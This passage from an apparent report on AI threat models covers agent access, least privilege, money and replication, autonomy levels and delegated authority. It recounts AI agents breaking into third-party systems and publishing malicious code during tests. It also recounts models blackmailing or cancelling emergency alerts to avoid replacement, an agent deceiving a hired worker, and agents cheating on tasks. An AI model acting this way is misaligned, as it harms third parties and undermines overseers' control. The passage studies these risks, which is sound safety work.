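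In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and concluded that none of the four would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models' own contribution varied across the incidents.

Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, attacked it in four separate runs, and obtained user data. In its July disclosure, Anthropic reported that the models in all three incidents had used basic techniques and found no complex vulnerabilities. In effect, the victims had left some access open too. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a somewhat weaker model, did much the same in the January incident, when it broke into a third party's machine and collected further credentials there.

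The incident involving Claude Mythos 5 depended more on the model's ability. The model set out to publish a malicious package in a public software registry and got the account it needed after several failed attempts. Fifteen real systems then installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The open registry and the systems that installed packages automatically made this possible, but the model also had to overcome a series of obstacles without help. A weaker model with the same network access would have been more likely to get stuck.

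Anthropic changed its view of why the models acted as they did. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they reached was simulated. In a later assessment, it described the models as reasoning in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their targets were real, and as recklessly willing to continue. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

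Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's run from points where the real company was within reach, changing only what the model read and leaving its access the same. The model acted against the company's system in about 69% of samples when nothing was changed, and in 67% when a record was added showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those samples the model read from the system without changing anything. A forceful note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Stating what is permitted can therefore make a large difference even when nothing enforces it, as long as the model is inclined to comply.

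In the third case, the testers deliberately gave the models internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, carried out 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks in July 2026. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

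Willison (2026) found the outcome unsurprising, given open access and no filters. Internet access let the agent reach real people and sites where anyone can open an account. No agent had to break out of its sandbox, the isolated machine in which it ran. But the agent also kept up a plan for more than a day and adapted when someone publicly identified the code as malicious. A weaker model could have opened an account and sent a crude message, but it would probably not have sustained the deception. The same internet access had therefore become more dangerous as models became more capable. AISI says it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

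The instructions also played a part. The prompt did not tell the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave people alone. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the published prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. The misconfiguration cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents acted the same way in other runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

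### Equal access, unequal behaviour

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI reported, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, although both models had open internet access and ran without their filters. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

A gap of that size between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance about one time in fifty if the runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 17 actions also belonged to a single sustained effort. The count therefore exaggerates the difference between the models, though some difference probably remains.

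The difference may arise because Sol was less able, or less inclined, to plan and carry out such a scheme. Sol may also have found the intended solution sooner, which would have given it less reason to look for another. AISI's figures do not separate these explanations, so Sol's two actions do not show that it could not have done what Mythos 5 did.

Anthropic's simulations suggest that propensity matters a great deal, at least among Claude models. Anthropic put eight of them through a capture-the-flag scenario with no legitimate solution and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as more capable than Mythos 5, so its rate should have been at least as high if ability were the only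 limit.

Anthropic advises caution about the exact rates. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model had correctly stated that some part of the situation was fake.

Another of its tests made the necessary steps easy, so that the result would depend more on willingness than on skill. None of the eight production models carried out the simulated attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat on tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. Mythos 5 never did so, although it had the same access and at least enough skill for these simple steps.

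A threat model of a misaligned system assumes the system is inclined to misbehave, so finding few incidents of misbehavior in testing provides little reassurance if the system still has access to the tools, credentials or networks it could misuse.

### Least privilege

The standard remedy for excess access is least privilege, one of the design principles Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with only the privileges that the job requires. The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to trace, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

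Least privilege is easy to apply to Miller and Shapiro's game of Solitaire, because its author knows before the game runs what it will need. A general-purpose agent is given its task in a sentence that may not specify what access it needs. If someone asks the accounts agent to sort out a problem with a Danish supplier, it may need last year's emails, the contract, the payment records or the supplier's website, and nobody knows which until the agent has looked. The company therefore tends to grant enough access for the widest task the agent might receive, and the agent keeps that access during narrower tasks. The cp command also needs broad access, because its author can't know which files it will be asked to copy.

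Even when the job is known, the agent's credentials may be too broad. PocketOS had created its Railway token to add and remove web domains. In a statement quoted by The Daily WTF, the company's founder says that Railway gave no warning that the token had authority over its whole interface, including the deletion of live data, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. No one had decided to give the agent this token, but it was on a disk that the agent could read. An operator who wants to know an agent's privileges has to count every credential the agent can reach. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since begun to reassess how finely its tokens divide permissions.

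Another reason internet access is difficult to divide is that the same site can allow both useful and harmful actions. AISI opened the connection so that agents could download tools, but a site that supplies programs may also let visitors open accounts, post messages and propose changes to other people's code. A list of permitted addresses does not separate these actions, so a filter would have to distinguish what the agent does on each site. AISI is now building finer network controls into these exercises and will require a reason for each grant of internet access. But it also wants to keep the tests realistic. Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could help them do.

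Limits on individual agents may also fail to limit a group of them. AISI's later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, which gave them access nobody had granted them. This again illustrates Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority, with a public website as the intermediary.

Finally, least privilege still leaves an agent with the access its job requires. The accounts agent must be able to make payments, so even if the company limits it to modest sums and approved suppliers, it can still pay a supplier twice. Making actions reversible helps with such mistakes. Before the PocketOS accident, someone who deleted a database through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both. This doesn't reduce the agent's privileges, but it gives the owner time to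 notice an error. The delay wouldn't help with the user data that Opus 4.7 downloaded, because restoring a database doesn't remove copies of it.

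## Money, computing power and copies

Least privilege is hardest to apply to money, because the person who grants it does not choose or list the affordances an agent can buy with it. Suppose the company gives the accounts agent a prepaid card with 1,000 euros on it. The agent could spend that on software, data, rented computers, an account on a paid service or a few hours of somebody's work.

In the earlier notation, the card adds B(A) to the agent's reachable capability for every set of affordances A that the agent can afford and that somebody will sell to it. Whether anyone will sell can matter as much as the price. An agent with a thousand euros can't rent a server if every provider asks for an identity document that the agent doesn't have. Money is at least easier to limit than an open internet connection, because it comes in countable amounts and runs out.

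Such a limit works for money that people give a system, but less well for money that the system earns or takes. A system needs little ability to spend money it has been given. To earn money, it must find something that people will pay for and keep its costs below its income. If it succeeds, it is no longer limited to its original budget. The difficulty of taking money depends mostly on the access a system already has, as with the accounts agent.

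*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defines resource acquisition as obtaining computational, financial or informational resources beyond an agent's intended scope. An agent that stayed within a loosely worded budget would not meet this definition, even if it bought something its owner had not foreseen.

### Running a business

The best evidence on whether AI agents can earn money comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run businesses. In *Vending-Bench*, its founders Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine, and charged them $2 a day. Each agent researched products, ordered them by email from simulated suppliers, and instructed a second agent to stock the machine and set prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days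 in a row. Each model had five runs, and one person did the task once for comparison.

| Operator | Mean final net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Net worth includes unsold stock, such as cans of soft drink. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one finished with more than $500 in cash. This matters for a threat model because a system cannot rent a server with unsold stock.

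Each step was simple, but small misunderstandings grew into breakdowns. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered when it had not arrived, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when its account was still charged the daily fee. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the point at which the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so limited memory does not seem to explain them.

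In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in a real office for about a month and lost money. The published prompt leaves the starting balance blank. The agent gave discounts, sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15.

In the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and gave the agent access to a browser, customer records and the purchase price of each item. By December 2025 the business had machines in three cities and rarely had a loss-making week. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. Anthropic considered the instruction to check prices and delivery times before quoting them one of the most useful changes. A human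 still had to approve every purchase.

Andon Labs has since made its simulation harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the final cash balance, which removes the problem of unsold stock. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent again starts with $500, and its instructions set a price of $100 per million output tokens (words or parts of words) for the text it generates.

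*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a competitive version of the test, in which three models could email one another under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn $63,000 in a year, more than five times as much, although that estimate does not come from this competition.

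The most real money given to an agent in these experiments was for running a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent built on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 was left after about five months. By then the shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI alone had cost about the same amount.

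Luna's actual results are probably worse than even these figures suggest. The figures imply spending of about $60,000, but five months' rent and the AI bill would come to $57,500, leaving almost nothing for stock and two employees' wages. Andon Labs is presumably covering some costs from outside the budget.

These shop experiments don't establish the most a misaligned system could earn, because the AI agents running the shops were mostly trying to be nice. Anthropic attributes many of its agent's bad deals to training that makes models helpful, and etailment reports that more ruthless models made higher profits in Andon Labs' tests. A system willing to cheat its customers might earn more with the same ability, at least until people stopped dealing with it.

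### Rogue replication

An AI system that can earn money is more dangerous if it can spend that money on running more copies of itself. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) analyses a scenario in which AI agents get hold of model weights outside anyone's control, raise money, buy or rent computing power, and use it to run more agents, which raise more money. METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents. Fraud could supply the income, lack of a legal identity would make hardware harder to buy but not impossible, and authorities might struggle to find machines spread over many places.

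Resources do much of the work in this threat model. Suppose that each copy brings in r dollars a month after its business expenses, that it costs c dollars a month to run, and that it costs s dollars to start another. If the copies spend their whole surplus on new copies, then

monthly growth = (r − c)/s

and the population shrinks if r is less than c. With invented values of $4,000 for both c and s, an income of $4,400 gives growth of 10% a month, or a threefold increase in a year. An income of $6,000 gives 50% a month, or a 130-fold increase. A small gain in income, or a grant of free computing power, can therefore separate a population that dies out from one that grows quickly. The formula assumes that the thousandth copy earns as much as the first, which is unlikely if they all sell the same thing or try the same fraud on a wary public.

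Luna would fail this test. Its revenue was about $4,000 a month, which roughly matched its AI costs and left almost nothing for rent, wages and stock. But shops are expensive to run, so this comparison is weak evidence about fraud, which needs no premises. A system running on rented hardware might also pay less for computing than Andon Labs pays Anthropic.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the separate steps of self-replication with a benchmark called RepliBench. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says success on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The best models in the third quarter of 2025 were strongest at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, but had more trouble installing themselves on the computers and keeping access to them. The 2025 paper that introduced RepliBench also lists service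 providers' identity checks as an obstacle.

Models do well at obtaining money on RepliBench but badly at running shops. The RepliBench tests isolate short steps in simplified environments, while running a shop requires recovering from mistakes over months. The UK AI Security Institute, which developed RepliBench, warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without instructions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticises many evaluations for reporting scores without connecting them to the risk of losing control.

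By the time of its report, the institute had not seen any model spontaneously try to replicate itself. The malicious package that Mythos 5 later published was not a copy of the model.

Two other developments have weakened the barriers since METR's analysis. First, open-weight models, which anyone can download, now trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, according to outside estimates that the institute cites. A system can run copies of an open-weight model without having to get the weights past the developer's security, as it would for a closed model. Second, companies have begun to give agents ways to pay, which can let the agents avoid the identity checks.

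80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 study of whether models could start "rogue deployments", which are copies that run inside AI companies without permission. An agent might take extra computing power to get a better score on a task rather than to survive. Training rewards models for solving a problem by any means available, or for convincing people that they have solved it, and METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent inside the company also needs no income, because the company has already paid for the computers.

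### Payment systems for agents

Mastercard and Visa introduced their first payment programmes for AI agents in 2025, and other firms followed. In August 2026 the financial company Mercury launched cards that give an agent its own payment credential, so it does not have to use a human's (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, 2026). A separate credential makes it easier to see which purchases the agent made and to cancel its card without cancelling anyone else's.

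The limits on these cards can be detailed. The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents* describes a virtual card that companies can restrict by amount, type of merchant, currency, region and period. The card can expire when a task ends, and software passes riskier payments to a human. A cap on the amount limits how much money the company can lose, while a restriction on merchants limits which affordances the agent can buy. Neither controls how the agent uses what it buys. If the company lets its agent rent computers for data analysis, the card network records a payment to a cloud provider whatever the agent runs there.

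Sunrate also lets authorised agents create cards themselves, within the company's rules. A limit on each card then does not limit total spending unless the company caps that too. The same problem arises when a company gives every copy of an agent its own budget. A hundred copies with 50 euros each can spend 5,000 euros in total.

Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines is meant to let AI agents buy data, computing power and access to other AI models, the purchases most relevant to these threat models. A company sets a task, a budget and a list of permitted operations, and the agent then pays without asking about each purchase. In a demonstration described in PSM's *Mastercard представила інструмент для автоматизованих платежів ШІ-агентів*, an agent planning an advertising campaign for a protein bar bought market research and eight images. It made nine payments to two suppliers without opening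 an account or obtaining an access key from either. Developers have early access, but Mastercard has not announced a wide launch.

Such systems make it easier for an agent to buy things, but they also give its owner records and limits that a borrowed credit card would not. Whether they increase risk therefore depends on what they replace. A restricted agent card is an improvement for a company that used to store its director's card number where agents could read it, but it is a new affordance if the company's agents previously could not pay at all.

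Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that many consumers still want to approve purchases themselves. That approval only helps if the payment system can tell who is acting. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that existing identity systems for agents cannot reliably prevent cloning or impersonation at scale. A merchant might therefore confirm that a credential is valid without knowing which copy of an agent is using it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests using smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that make payments only when set conditions are met, to enforce restrictions on what agents can buy. This would make the restrictions harder to ignore, but someone would still have to decide which services are safe to sell.

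### What more copies add

Computing power can make one copy think for longer or run many copies at once. A new copy starts with all the skills of the original, so it doesn't need the training that a newly hired bookkeeper would. Copies can make repeated attempts in parallel, subject to the limits described earlier, and can divide up work, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

How much time this saves depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. If a fraction f of a task is sequential and n copies share the rest perfectly, they finish faster by a factor of

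1 / (f + (1 − f)/n)

If a fifth of a task has to be done sequentially, ten copies of an agent can finish it 3.6 times as fast as one copy, and a hundred copies can finish it 4.8 times as fast. No number of copies can finish it more than five times as fast. Copies also don't shorten waits for other parties. If a bank takes two days to open an account, an agent with a thousand copies still waits two days.

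Copies are also poor at catching one another's mistakes. Suppose two copies each miss a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss it 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, both would miss it about 8% of the time, so the second copy would barely help.

Project Vend illustrates the correlation but did not measure it. In the second phase, Anthropic put the shopkeeper under an AI "CEO" that ran on the same underlying model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign. A human had to tell them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. Anthropic observed that the CEO shared many of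 the shopkeeper's blind spots.

A third agent, which designed and ordered merchandise, was more useful. Anthropic attributes this partly to the agent's clearly separate role. The agent also had its own tools. Copies of a model can complement each other when they do different work or see different information.

Shared blind spots hinder a group of misaligned copies, since the copies may miss flaws in each other's plans. But the same blind spots make accidents worse. If thousands of companies let agents built on one model control their payments, the same misleading invoice could fool many of the agents in the same week. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic warned that failures could cascade when many agents are built on similar models.

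A system with money can be less limited by what its copies can do together. It can pay for access to another company's model and have that model check its plans. Mastercard's tool already lets agents buy such access.

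## Autonomy and authority delegated by people

In Project Vend, a person had to approve every purchase the shopkeeping agent wanted to make. Anthropic could have dropped that rule quickly, which would have given the agent more autonomy without making it any better at running a shop.

### Two kinds of autonomy

Gipiškis and colleagues noted that some definitions of autonomy concern what a system can do and others concern the absence of oversight. This section calls the first self-sufficiency and the second latitude. Self-sufficiency is how much a system can do without help. It usually grows through training or better tools, and a time horizon is one way to measure it. Latitude is how much the system's operators allow it to do without a human check.

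Suppose a clerk reviews each of the accounts agent's payments before it goes out, and then the finance director turns on automatic approval. The agent's latitude rises sharply, although its weights, tools and credentials stay the same. Latitude can also stay low when self-sufficiency is high, as with a very capable model that has to ask permission before every step.

Latitude affects a threat model because a check is one more obstacle on the path to harm. If the clerk spots a fraudulent payment with probability c, and a theft takes n payments, the chance that all of them get past the clerk is

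(1 − c)^n

If a clerk catches half of fraudulent payments, the chance that ten all go through is about 0.1%. If the same clerk opens only one payment in five, c falls to 10% and the chance rises to 35%. With automatic approval it is 100%. An agent facing the attentive clerk would need far more convincing invoices to do as well. The formula overstates the clerk's effectiveness because it treats each judgement as independent, when someone who has accepted a fake supplier once will probably accept it again.

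Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed a scale with five levels, which they named after the role left to the user. Applied to the accounts agent, it looks like this:

| Level | User's role | What the accounts agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests how to record an invoice when the clerk asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the month's invoices with the clerk, who can take over any of them |
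| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for the clerk's preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, and asks only in specified cases, such as payments above 1,000 euros |
| 5 | Observer | Pays everything itself while the clerk watches |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a choice developers can make separately from capability. They illustrate this by varying only the user's role while keeping the model, tools, environment and request the same. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which decreases when an agent has fewer tools. An agent that runs unattended all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

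Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system, so a low level does not guarantee that a person is involved. An agent that takes every instruction from a second agent is at level 1 even if no human reads their messages. The levels also describe how an agent is designed to be used, and people may use it differently. If a clerk approves everything without reading it, a level 4 agent operates at level 5 in practice.

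*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a risk-management scheme for grading agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the scale's five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones.

Other scales combine how much a system is allowed to do with how much it can do without help. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that two systems of equal raw capability can pose very different risks. They grade autonomy from 0 to 4. At level 3, a system works for long periods with delegated authority over external actions. At level 4, it can acquire resources, start sub-agents or modify its own deployment. Acquiring resources takes skill as well as permission, so a system could reach level 4 because its model improved or because its operator relaxed the rules.

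*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the levels of autonomy that Morris and colleagues published in 2023 as rising with progress in capability, whereas Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes the same work as treating autonomy as a deployment choice separable from capability. The two readings are compatible if greater capability makes a level of autonomy feasible and the operator can still choose a lower one.

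### How much latitude people grant

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, its users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

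Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people often interrupt after the agent has acted, which is tolerable for a file edit but less so for a payment. The trend may also partly reflect which users stayed. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up since mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions was unusually keen and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

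The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The smooth rise is some evidence for this, but users may take weeks to bring harder tasks to a new model, which would hide a jump.

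Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A human appeared to be in the loop in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler, where an agent makes the most decisions.

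Autonomy varies even more between products than between users. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) used the five-level scale to describe 30 widely used agents on sale at the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly operate at levels 1 to 3 and wait for the next prompt. Browser agents operate at levels 4 and 5, and some give users no easy way to intervene before the task is finished. Platforms on which companies build their own agents operate at level 1 or 2 while a customer is designing an agent, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, and an incoming email can trigger it with nobody present.

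Nearly all 30 products run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so differences between models are unlikely to explain most of this spread. Staufer and colleagues also found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but found none for four that act autonomously. They relied on public documents and did not test the products, so some of the four may have an undocumented way to stop them. They also selected products partly for their autonomy, so the index is a poor guide to AI products in general.

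An October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers suggests that organisations are loosening their checks on AI (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Of those surveyed, 70% said their AI now acts without sign-off in cases where a person had to approve the step a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent change a live system with nobody checking its work. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

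TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* identifies the company behind the survey as Illumio, which sells security software that limits which systems can connect to each other. Illumio therefore benefits if customers worry about unchecked agents. The 70% figure is also a share of organisations, and an organisation that stopped reviewing a single minor task would count towards it, so the figure is consistent with Anthropic's finding that most tool calls still have a human in the loop.

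Zorz reports that a quarter of respondents named explicit limits on what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than named any other control. An Illumio executive says companies find these limits hard to write for a new agent, so they plan to add them once they understand it better, but seldom do.

Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes another survey, of 3,600 business decision-makers at large companies. Depending on the type of AI, 54% to 59% said their teams' systems could either act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. One type was robotic process automation, which companies ran unattended long before language models, so these figures are weaker evidence of a recent change.

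### Authority that comes with a role

A system has delegated authority when people or other machines carry out its decisions. An agent that draws up a warehouse's rota, for instance, determines who is in the building on Sunday night, even if it has no password for the doors. An outsider who wanted the building empty would have to break into the rota software or impersonate a manager, but the agent would only have to schedule no one, because the staff expect a rota from it and will follow it.

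An AI can therefore need very little ability to cause harm. Staff would probably question some instructions, though, such as a rota that left the building empty for a month. The authority to give instructions is most dangerous when a harmful instruction looks routine or a machine carries it out.

Security specialists have long worried about insiders, people who harm an organisation through access it has given them, and many now count AI agents among them. In a survey of 600 security chiefs for the vendor Trellix, described in Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026), 78% included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. Companies that had suffered insider incidents attributed an average of 28% of them to AI or other autonomous systems, 43% to human carelessness and 29% to deliberate abuse by people. The survey does not show how many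 of the incidents were serious.

### The agentic misalignment experiments

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on whether models would abuse a trusted role. It tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers as agents at fictional companies, where they could read company email and send messages. A model would learn from the emails that the company planned to replace it, that the company's plans conflicted with its assigned goal, or both. Anthropic called harmful responses to such pressure "agentic misalignment".

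In one scenario, the emails also revealed that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie* gives blackmail rates ranging from 96% for the highest-scoring Claude and Gemini models to 12% for Llama 4. In another, the model could leak confidential information. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked it in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's models leaked it in 99% or 100%. The models all had the same access, and Sonnet 3.6 was the direct predecessor of Sonnet 3.7. Differences in ability cannot plausibly explain such a wide gap, so most of it must come from propensity.

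The third scenario best illustrates delegated authority. The company had assigned the model to monitor emergency alerts and given it a tool for cancelling them. Willison recounts that the executive in charge of shutting the model down was trapped in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels, and that an automated alert had gone out to the emergency services. According to Fortune (2025), a majority of the models were willing to take actions that led to the executive's death when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals.

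Cancelling an emergency alert was the gravest harm in the experiments and the easiest to bring about. The model monitoring alerts only had to call one tool, whereas a blackmailer has to notice a secret, work out who would fear its exposure and write a credible threat. The model did not have to deceive the emergency services about its authority, because cancelling alerts was its job. A faulty script that cancelled every alert would have had the same effect. Limiting the model to the permissions it needed, known as least privilege, would not have helped much, because it needed to be able to cancel false alarms. The company could have required a person to confirm each cancellation, which would have reduced the model's autonomy without changing its role.

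The setting was highly artificial. Fortune quotes Anthropic as calling the alert scenario "extremely contrived" and saying it did not think anyone would set up current models like this. In the summary of the experiments reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic says it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed agent would do these things. But the experiments show that a model that normally refuses harmful requests may still choose a harmful action while doing a job.

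Some models may also have suspected that they were being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being evaluated. Tests may therefore understate how often a model would act this way in a situation it believes is real. But Anthropic did not control what the model believed, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

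PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* reports that when Anthropic directly instructed models not to jeopardise human safety or disclose confidential information, the misbehaviour became less frequent but did not stop.

All 16 models are now old. Anthropic's 2026 simulations, described earlier, can't establish a trend because they used a different scenario, but they again showed wide differences between models from a single developer. The forceful note from the operator that stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays worked better than instructions did in 2025, though this result is for one model in one situation.

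### Delegated work inside AI laboratories

Stix and colleagues list AI research and development as a high-stakes deployment context, along with the military and critical infrastructure. An agent at an AI company may write the code that trains the next model, run the tests used to judge whether that model is safe, or maintain the software that monitors other agents. An outsider would need great skill to break into these systems, but the agent has access because its work requires it. A flaw the agent introduced could also affect everyone who uses the next model.

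This delegation is growing quickly, at least at one company. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic says humans supervise this work. It also says its own models made the ratings, so the exact share is uncertain.

Supervision can mean anything from reading every line of code to glancing at a summary of the results. Anthropic reported that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in its employees' Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The simplest explanation is that the agent needed less correction. However, a misaligned system that did good work nearly all the time would produce the same figures, and its supervisors would have less and less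 reason to look closely.

### People as a route to further access

Agents routinely ask people for more access, and most of the time they have a good reason. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the stops were to request missing credentials, tokens or access, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Users who regularly see such requests have little reason to find one suspicious. Stix and colleagues advise organisations to plan for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting further affordances and permissions, but a misaligned agent might get these just by asking in the usual way.

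An AI might be able to persuade people to grant authority that they would refuse if simply asked. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donations are stronger evidence than a change of opinion in a questionnaire, because people gave up money. Still, giving to a cause differs from handing over a password, which an employer may have forbidden and a colleague may notice. In AISI's July 2026 tests, Mythos 5 used several invented people to pressure an open-source maintainer into accepting its code, but the maintainer refused.

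One person's refusal may not stop an agent that can ask many people. If each person independently had a 95% chance of refusing, an agent that asked 20 people would have a 64% chance of getting at least one to agree. Someone who refuses might report the agent before anyone agrees, so this approach works best for requests that seem too ordinary to report.

An agent with money can also hire people. The best-known case is from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. During a safety test, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The case shows that a paid worker can remove an obstacle that stops a program, without knowing who the client is.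 Because the testers had set up the situation, it isn't evidence that GPT-4 would have thought of this and done it alone.

Luna, Andon Labs' shopkeeping agent, had two human employees. Staff who work for an agent every day can see much of what it does and may object, but someone hired online for an hour sees only one task, which may be harmless by itself. Hired people can also supply things that a program lacks however skilled it is, such as hands, a face and an identity document.

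There is less evidence on how carefully people review what agents ask of them. The high rates of automatic approval in Claude Code show that many users do not review individual actions. In the survey of large companies described by Help Net Security, 45% of respondents believed their staff used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability. This result reflects respondents' opinions of their colleagues and concerns output rather than requests for access. None of these figures measures how often people refuse dangerous requests from agents they work with, which is the information needed for a threat model.

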